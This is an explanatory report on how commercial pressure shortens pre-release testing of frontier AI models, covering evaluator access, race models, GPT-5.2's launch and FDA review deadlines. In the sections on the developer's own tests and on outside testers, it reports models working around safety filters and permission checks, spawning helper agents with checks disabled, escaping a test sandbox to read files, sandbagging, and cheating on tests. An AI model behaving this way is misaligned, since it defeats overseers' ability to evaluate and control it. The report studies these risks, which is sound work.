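# Commercial pressure and the testing of advanced AI models before release

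## Who tests a new AI model before customers get it

A frontier AI model is a program, among the most advanced of its day, that a company trains on huge amounts of text, code and other data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers build these models and sell access to them. Before a new model goes on sale, the developer tests it and sometimes lets outsiders test it too. This pre-deployment evaluation covers what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A safeguard is anything that stops the model from helping with dangerous requests, such as a filter on its answers. Testing takes time and money, while customers, investors and rivals put pressure on the developer to release early. How much that pressure can affect the testing depends largely on who runs the tests and who decides what the testers may see.

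This section uses Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, as its example. Anthropic offers the model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 is for general use and has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does), but Anthropic relaxes some of the filters for customers it has vetted. If an insurer builds an assistant for its claims staff on Fable 5.1, several groups will have tested the model before those staff use it, and they will have seen quite different things.

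### Training and the developer's own tests

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or, at Anthropic, snapshots. A checkpoint from the middle of training may be weaker or behave worse than the version on sale, so its test results are evidence about the product only to the extent that the two are alike. Anthropic took its published results from the final snapshots unless it noted otherwise. Developers also make a "helpful-only" version, which answers all requests, even harmful ones. Testers want it because a refusal hides what the model can do. If the ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not how much biology it knows.

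Some developers run quick automated tests during training to catch sudden jumps in ability, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these models. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that developers use to compare models. A jump in a dangerous area is a reason to test more closely and tighten security. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence, because an unfinished model may score worse than it would after fine-tuning.

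Developers have three main ways to test a nearly finished model, each more expensive than the last. The cheapest is to compare it with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably adds no risk in that area. If the comparison is inconclusive, testers ask experts where an amateur weapon-maker would get stuck, for instance in handling laboratory procedures, and check whether the model removes the obstacle. The most expensive method is a simulation in which novices attempt safe stand-ins for the stages of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure the difference. All three methods depend on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show the most it can do, because a dangerous model can score low if testers do this carelessly.

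The developer's staff see far more of a new model than anyone else. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. They also reviewed training data, analysed the model's internal workings and monitored its internal deployment (use by the company's own people and systems), which often begins before public release. They found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and a few in which it started helper agents with those checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so an outsider with a limited number of requests would be very unlikely to see one.

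Internal deployment also makes it less clear when testing should happen. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the private evaluator Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the point that matters, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

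The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep the team that assesses a model separate from the team that builds it. Both teams still work for the same company, which is a good part of the case for bringing in outside testers.

### What outside testers can see

An external evaluator is a private or government organization, other than the developer, that tests the model. Private evaluators include Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR. METR tested Anthropic's new model, and Anthropic says the findings are consistent with its own view that the model poses a low risk of automating AI research. Another partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

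These testers' access depends on the arrangement, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three. Some organisations run their own tests on early checkpoints. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave versions with and without safeguards to the organisations working on biology and cybersecurity, and let several others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Other assessors review OpenAI's methods and results without repeating the experiments, which may need more computing power than they have. Individual experts try a helpful-only model on their own scenarios and rate how much it would help a novice.

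Access to the chain of thought matters because a model may sandbag, or deliberately do worse when it detects a test, and its answers alone may not reveal this. Apollo Research (2026) goes further and asks for "white-box" access, which lets testers examine the model's internals as well as its output, arguing that a deceptive model able to recognise a test could appear harmless throughout and behave differently with customers.

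External evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Axios found that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on requests. The cap makes it harder to elicit the model's full abilities, because a team that uses up its quota after one attempt at each task cannot know what the model would manage on the fiftieth. The testing window, the time an evaluator has with a model before the release decision, also limits what evaluators can learn.

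The British and American governments have their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for their abilities and for the risk of misuse, and has at times had deep access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers models at several stages of development, internal security information, and data on the filters they were trying to get round. The American evaluator was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST, its parent institute, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its web page. The center concentrates on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers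 frequently sent it versions of their models with reduced safeguards.

### The release decision and what reaches the customer

The developer decides whether to release a model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the decision-makers are typically senior enough to stop a launch, and they formally accept any remaining risk. Some companies separate them from the testers so that the testers are not directly subject to the project's pressures. A release gate is a point at which a model cannot proceed until someone has reviewed specified evidence. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which test results require stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such frameworks. External evaluators supply evidence for the release decision. At Anthropic, their findings inform the decision, but the evaluators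 do not make it.

The developer writes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and publishes it with the model. The one for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and is by far the fullest account a customer will get. Launch announcements are shorter and rely on headline scores, which are single benchmark results or leaderboard ranks that a company uses to advertise a model or a buyer uses to choose one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a rival model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The second score makes ExploitBench a saturated test, meaning that models score so high on it that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them or rule out a danger.

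The insurer now gets access, usually through an API, which lets its own software send requests to the model and receive answers. It may buy this access from the developer or from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft that hosts models from several companies. Either way, it can also read the system card, but it cannot examine the weights or the training data, and it will not learn of tests the developer left unpublished. The developer may keep monitoring the model after release. OpenAI monitors outside use of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what people intended, wherever the model operates tools.

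Before claims staff use the model, the insurer writes standing instructions, attaches its policy documents and connects the assistant to a claims database. Nobody earlier in the supply chain has tested that combination, and such additions can change the model's behaviour considerably. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 inside its own chat product, the product's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests. A business that builds on the API and writes its own instructions should not assume it will get the same improvement. It needs to run an acceptance test, which means testing the model on its own work before putting it into use. The wider public also depends on this step because, as Miriam Vogel of the organisation EqualAI told Axios, most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it.

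### Three questions that need separate answers

Tests of a new AI model address at least three questions: what it can do, whether it could cause serious harm, and whether it works for a particular customer's task.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 beat its predecessors on most tests of ability and showed the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released.

How much harm a model could cause depends on its abilities, who can use it, and what its safeguards stop. Anthropic judged that the model underlying Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. The company still released Fable 5.1 to the public, with filters meant to block such help. An assessment of the underlying model's abilities alone would overestimate the danger of the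 product, but it is needed to show what someone who stole the weights could do. Ability tests can also be inconclusive. The helpful-only version scored in the range linked to a risk threshold on a test of running online influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people to be influenced were simulated.

Neither answer shows whether the insurer's assistant will work. When answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a mistake costs. In an invented example, an older model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 20, while a newer one gets 76 right and 17 wrong and declines 7. If the score is right answers minus wrong ones, the models are almost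 level, at 60 and 59. If each wrong answer costs the insurer five times what a right answer saves, the older model scores 70 − 50 = 20 and the newer one 76 − 85 = −9. The insurer's real questions concern its own policies, with the documents at hand, so the published result is at most a hint about what to test.

The safeguards can also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests. A firm that checks its clients' software for weaknesses might consider the model capable enough and agree with the decision to release it, but still be unable to use it for part of the job.

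Likewise, a month of accurate claims summaries in the insurer's own trial doesn't show whether the model would help someone with a pathogen, because nobody in the claims department asks it for such help.

### Access by the developer's consent

Outside evaluators can mostly test unreleased models only with the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that since companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He also attributed short testing windows and limited access to this voluntary arrangement. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome finding or asks for two more weeks has to consider whether the developer will give it access to the next model.

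The contracts add to the developer's control. Outside assessors at OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, it says, to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Under one contract excerpt OpenAI has released, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. Another lets researchers publish noncommercial work freely if the results come from a publicly available version. The findings that need permission are thus those made before release, when they could still affect the decision to release the model. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published their own reports after OpenAI's review. A detailed report from such a group is good evidence, but when a group publishes nothing, an outsider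 cannot tell whether it found nothing, had no time to look or lacked permission to publish.

Government evaluators need access to a developer's models, though not its money. Ticong reported that Anthropic declined to give the UK AI Security Institute Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. Later in September 2026, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By mid-October it had withdrawn its request that the companies hold models back (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). For some weeks, then, the British testers' access depended on the US government as well as the companies.

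The US center also works by agreement. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web noted that the companies can withdraw at any time and that the agreements give the center no power to block a release. In the European Union, a code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define "appropriate".

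Critics doubt the center's independence. Tech Policy Press argued that its evaluations, however rigorous, are not free of industry influence. Officials also recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and some critics fear that its findings could be softened or suppressed as a result. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the center more money. Its budget is small, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has also stopped publishing its research, so customers who want to know what it found in a new model have to rely largely on what the developer chooses to report.

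## How customer demand leads to less testing

Customer demand pushes developers to test less, even though customers don't ask for less testing. Customers buy from whichever company has the best model available, so a developer that delays a finished model for two more weeks of tests loses some revenue to its rivals. That loss appears in its accounts within weeks, while a danger the extra tests might have caught may never affect them, because the harm may not happen or may hurt people who aren't customers.

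### From the customer's choice to the test schedule

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a January survey of senior executives at 100 very large companies by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It found that 81% of the companies were testing or using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. In the survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models in their business, and 46% of OpenAI's were using GPT-5.2, which had gone on sale only seven weeks before the firm published the results. A survey from the firm in June 2025 had already found that buyers want the latest model immediately.

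a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and the survey's sample was not random. a16z warns that the sample may lean towards companies that are ahead of the market in using AI, which are presumably also the quickest to upgrade. The figures also don't measure how much business a developer loses by delaying a release. A company that moves from one Claude model to the next stays with Anthropic, and it might have been willing to wait another month. Anthropic's growth is better evidence that new models win business from rivals. Between May 2025 and the survey, it gained more ground among these large companies than any other leading developer, which Wang and colleagues credit to its most advanced models. Executives who used Claude for software development and data analysis consistently gave its rapid gains in ability as the reason.

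A customer that already has three model families set up can send its next project to whichever is best that month. Moving a running project is harder because staff have written instructions for one model, connected it to the company's databases and learned how it behaves. Wang and colleagues found that these switching costs are rising. Many of OpenAI's customers still run older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough". The difficulty of switching gives a developer some protection, since few existing customers will leave over a two-week delay. But it also makes each new project worth more to the developer that wins it. The average company in the survey was spending about $7 million a year on language models and expected to spend $11.6 million in 2026.

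Investors add to the pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they needed a steady supply of better models to justify their valuations. Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expansion over five years, which the developers have to earn back.

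The launch date depends partly on what competitors do. According to The Verge (2025), OpenAI's planned dates often move because of development problems, a shortage of server capacity, or a rival's announcement. The first two usually delay a launch, but a rival's announcement can bring it forward, and then some of the planned work has to be shortened or dropped.

When development runs late but the launch date holds, testing usually loses time because it comes last. Suppose a developer plans to finish training on 1 March, test for four weeks and launch on 29 March. If training overruns by ten days and the launch date stays the same, 18 days remain for testing, even though nobody has decided that this model needs less of it. The developer has to finish training before it can sell the model, but it can launch with testing incomplete, and customers would not notice on launch day. Slow tests, such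 as trials with novices or work by an external evaluator, are the most likely to be cut, whereas a benchmark may take only hours. The developer also has less time to fix the problems testers find and to test the fixes. Testing checkpoints during training makes up for only part of the lost time.

### What a few weeks' delay costs

A rough calculation shows how much revenue a delayed release could cost. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Suppose that 5% of this, an invented figure, would go to a rival while a new model was not on sale. A day's delay would then cost Anthropic a little over $9 million, a week's about $65 million, and a delay of 20 business days (four calendar weeks) about $260 million.

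If four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%, the expected benefit to the company is 1% of what the disaster would cost it. A delay that costs $260 million therefore pays off only if the company itself would lose more than about $26 billion in the disaster.

The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If the company would have spent half of the lost revenue on running the model, its lost profit is only half as large and the threshold falls to $13 billion. If a fifth of the lost business stays with the rival for a further year, the delay costs about $930 million and the threshold rises to $93 billion. The benefit of testing is the least certain number. If four weeks of tests reduce the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, the original threshold becomes $260 billion. A manager who wants to launch can defend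 a low estimate of this benefit as easily as a cautious colleague can defend a high one, whereas both have a sales forecast to consult for the lost revenue.

The calculation changes again when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay a tenth through lawsuits and lost customers. Four weeks of testing would save the world $1 billion on average, but the delay would cost the developer $260 million. The developer's share of the saving would be only $100 million, so it would lose $160 million by waiting. It would have to bear at least 26% of the damage before waiting made financial sense. The delay would cost society less than $260 million, because customers would spend most of that money on a rival's model and get something useful for it.

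Executives may care about a disaster for reasons other than money, which the calculation leaves out. It also treats the rival's behavior as fixed, although the rival is making the same calculation.

### Why a company that wants to test more may not

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where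 e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams, that none knows how capable anyone is, and that all have chosen the same s. One team considers lowering its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win taken from a rival is worth s × e, since the rival's AI would have worked with probability s and the team would then have lost e. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has now made a disaster more likely by ε. Cutting corners stops paying when the gain, se/μ, equals the cost, 1/n, which gives

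s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at s = 0.5, a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams settle at 0.2, which makes it 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, the danger disappears.

In the market for AI models, e is roughly what a company loses when a rival launches first, so e is higher when customers find it difficult or expensive to switch products. When μ is low, developers are so evenly matched that saving a few weeks on testing can decide who leads.

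In the model, knowing more can also make disaster more likely. When two fully hostile teams learn their own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster at μ = 1 rises from 50% to 67%. If both capabilities are known, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. By this reasoning, public leaderboards would be a source of danger because they show every developer how close the runner-up is.

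Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one prize, but the AI business has more than one. In the a16z survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so coming second still pays well. Developers also release models repeatedly, which gives them chances to build trust or retaliate that the teams in Armstrong's model don't have. But those teams cut corners even though they suffer the full damage from a disaster, and companies that expect others to bear most of the damage have even less reason to be careful.

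Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the same difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) restates the argument as a sequence in which one company tests less to launch sooner, the others match it, and all end up investing less in safety than they would like while their positions in the race stay much the same. With the figures above, a developer that cuts its testing from four weeks to one gains about $195 million in sales if its rival keeps to four. If the rival also cuts to one week, the gain disappears and customers get two poorly tested models.

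This argument depends on the companies preferring that everyone test for longer. If they do, an agreement they can trust may be enough. But if they are content to test little because outsiders would bear the harm, an agreement among themselves won't help much, and someone else has to change their incentives.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the risk from racing comes from the contest for commercial leadership and how much comes from each developer ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Gan models three developers passing through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they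 would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the commercial contest and the rest to developers ignoring the danger to others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share drops to 44%.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into research. Impatience and the shared danger explained only about a tenth of the incentive needed for that, so Gan set the strength of the contest to account for the rest. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of how the model was fitted. The model also covers the pace of research and holds safety effort fixed, so it can't show whether developers would shorten testing.

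Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. But if every developer published its research findings at once, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan also cites recent work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. These results complicate the earlier finding about information. It seems that learning a rival's score can tempt a company to rush, whereas sharing the research behind the score removes the lead that made rushing worthwhile.

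There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data supported neither of the researchers' two predictions, that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their taste for risk would affect their choices.

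The other player's choices did seem to matter. After an opponent made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. It was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. All the risk in the game fell on the player who took it, so the experiment can't show what people do when the risk falls on strangers.

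Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a petition for an international system to slow AI development. They acknowledged that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Employees are well placed to know, but the belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not be the first to slow down.

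### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether competition from a rival led a company to change a launch date and, if so, how the change affected testing.

In mid-November, Google released Gemini 3, which did very well on benchmarks. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), which drew on a report in The Information, a technology news site, Altman wanted more people and computing power for ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. He also said that OpenAI would release a new model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo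 from its own sources.

OpenAI had a lot to lose. Goldman noted that the company hoped to raise another $100 billion and needed its subscription revenue to keep growing. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* put its spending commitments at $1.4 trillion.

Several outlets then reported that the date had moved. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* said that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and brought it forward in direct response to Gemini 3. The reports were not independent. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, for instance, relied on Tom Warren of The Verge for the original plan. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* said that some employees had reportedly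 asked for a later date.

OpenAI denied that Google had set the timing. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". According to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, Simo also said that the model had been in development for many months and that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident it has followed its safety protocols. Executives also said that selected customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so, as Kahn points out, the model must have existed before the memo.

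Simo's account and the press reports are more compatible than they first seem, because a model can be in development for months and still be released two weeks early. They conflict over why the model came out that week. On that question, the reports rely on unnamed sources, and Simo had an obvious interest in the answer. The release date probably moved, though by weeks at most.

None of these reports shows that the testing suffered. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve the model, which may or may not have included safety work. The customers' trials are weak evidence that the testing didn't suffer, because businesses such as Shopify and Zoom were checking whether GPT-5.2 did their work well, not whether it was dangerous. To settle the question, an outsider would need the original test plan and a record of anything OpenAI dropped from it.

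Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. The pressure on a launch date comes from how managers expect a rival to affect their sales, and they have to act on that forecast even if it later proves too pessimistic.

### Review deadlines for new drugs

Better evidence on how deadlines affect safety work comes from medicine, where researchers can count decisions and follow the results for years. In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster decisions. The agency had to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for the most important drugs and within twelve months (later ten) for the others. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

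Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before the deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had severe safety problems, against 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind.

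The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, said that the agency's own records had missed others, and published the raw data with new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The ratio between the two rates was nearly 5 before the correction and 3 after it. The new percentages amount to only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so four or five warnings matter a lot.

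*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, examined both approval timing and safety for 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once a six-month deadline applied, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

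The safety analysis covered 337 drugs from the deadline years and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush hurt the final stage of review, when officials settle the label warnings and the plan for managing risks.

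Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 paper, also disputed the 2012 analysis. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that it contains clear errors and leaves out obvious alternative explanations. With cleaner data and more controls, they found the link with safety "neither robust nor statistically significant". One possible alternative explanation is that a drug that is hard to judge takes longer to review, which makes it more likely to reach the deadline, and is also more likely to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushes.

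The evidence that approvals clustered before the deadline is therefore stronger than the evidence that patients were harmed. Harm is plausible but contested, and the deadlines also brought useful drugs to patients sooner.

Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might accept worse decisions to meet a deadline. Everyone sees a missed deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. An AI developer faces the same imbalance with fewer protections. FDA reviewers earn nothing from a drug's sales, while a developer sells the model it judges. The FDA's shortest deadline was six months, while GPT-5.2 came out less than a month after its predecessor.

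### When customers reward careful testing

Large companies care about more than the newest features. In the a16z survey, 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, and gave trust as one reason, along with easier integration and purchasing. Over a third preferred closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, partly for data security. A developer will lose business if its model leaks a client's files or puts mistakes in its spreadsheets, and it can avoid this by testing. Easy switching adds to the incentive to test, because a customer with three model families already set up can drop an unreliable one as quickly as an outdated one.

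GPT-5.2 offers some support for this view. According to The Verge, OpenAI responded to a strong rival by putting off new projects to work on ChatGPT's speed and reliability. Competition made this kind of quality more urgent, even if it also moved the release date.

Google's experience is more mixed. It was hurt both by waiting to release a chatbot and by mistakes in the AI products it later released, and it is hard to say which hurt it more. Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but was not ready to release it because, as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said, it "still had a lot of issues". Goldman describes the outcry over false and ahistorical images from Gemini after Google did release its AI products, and the ridicule over search summaries that included advice to eat glue and rocks. Yet by October 2025 Gemini had 650 million monthly users, and a month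 later its new version was alarming OpenAI.

Customers are most likely to punish a developer for faults that are obvious, frequent and harmful to them. If a business sends a model 1,000 requests a day and one answer in 100 contains an obvious error, its staff will see ten errors a day and probably complain within the week. They may also catch the problem in a trial before they buy. If the model does something dangerous once in ten million requests, the same business would wait about 27 years on average to see it. A developer serving billions of requests would cause that harm hundreds of times, but across so many customers that few would ever have a reason to leave.

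Publicity can partly make up for this. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide, and other suits blamed it for suicides. OpenAI presented test results at the launch showing that the model handled self-harm and emotional dependence better than its predecessors. Only a tiny share of conversations can have ended in a death, but families, courts and reporters had made the danger visible, so the company now had something to gain from testing for it. Mills heard the prospect of liability cited as a reason to expect safer AI. It works in a similar way, though usually after someone has been hurt.

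The commercial reward for testing is weakest when the victim has no dealings with the developer. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the insurer from the previous section still gets accurate summaries of its claims, and it may never learn which model the criminal used. A scandal large enough to make the insurer stop using the model would probably put it off other developers' models too, so developers that test carefully would also lose sales.

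## How much time a thorough evaluation needs

Two published standards put the time needed to evaluate an unfamiliar model at 20 business days (four working weeks) or more. Most outside evaluators whose testing windows are on record had three weeks or less, and one had three working days. Although a benchmark can finish overnight, running the tests is only a small part of the work.

### The work, step by step

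Evaluators have no standard timetable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on the protocols and scope of outside evaluations, or on how to act on the results. The schedule below is therefore invented, and real teams overlap the stages. In it, an external team has 20 business days to find out whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The team already has a set of simulated networks for models to attack.

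Before the 20 days begin, the evaluator and the developer agree on which version of the model the team will get, how many requests it may send, and what it may publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards and a single contact person at the developer would shorten these talks. Without them, the team may discover on the third day that their version of the model refuses half the tasks or that they can't read its chain of thought.

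The team spends days 1 and 2 connecting the model to the simulated networks and checking that its commands arrive. Without this check, a model whose commands never reached the network would look harmless.

On days 3 to 6, the team adapts its tests. Tasks written for last year's models may be too easy or may not cover what is new. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment, even in a model that scores lower on the usual benchmarks. The team also writes down how it will score the results, so that nobody can adjust the criteria afterwards. Adapting the tests is one of the first steps teams drop when time is short. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, or build the software that gives a model its tools. They fall back on public benchmarks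 and shared prompts, and miss dangers that these were not designed to find.

Elicitation runs from day 7 to day 10, and the team should continue until the model's results stop improving. If the team stops too early, it will underestimate what the model can do, and a criminal with months to experiment may get much more out of it.

The main runs take days 11 to 13, and then the team spends two days reading transcripts, the records of what the model did. Without reading them, the team can't tell whether a score of 0 out of 50 means that the model was unable to do the tasks, refused them, or lost its connection halfway through. It also can't tell whether a model got a high score by finding the answers in the test environment. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that models have started to cheat more in tests.

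On days 16 and 17, the team repeats the runs that broke down for technical reasons. Counting them as failures by the model would understate its abilities, while dropping them would leave fewer results and might exclude the hardest tasks, whose long runs have more chances to break.

The team spends days 18 and 19 testing the safeguards. It attacks the version with filters switched on to see whether a customer could reach the abilities measured earlier. Without this step, the results describe the underlying model and not the product. Two days is a short time for this, since outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

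The team writes its report on day 20, and the developer then needs more time to act on it. METR finished testing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on 9 September 2024, and OpenAI launched them on 12 September. Three days is enough time to call off a launch, but hardly enough to retrain a model or rebuild a filter and test it again. For GPT-5, METR gave preliminary results six days before the release.

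A team with three days instead of 20 has to leave most of this out. According to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access to first establish what is relevant to the decision. For instance, if the release depends on whether the filters can be bypassed, the team should try to bypass them and leave measuring the model's abilities to the developer.

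### Access to the model, to information and to time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of access: time, access to the model itself, and information about the training data, the product's configuration, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. With black-box access to the model, an evaluator sends requests and reads the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it works.

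Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels.

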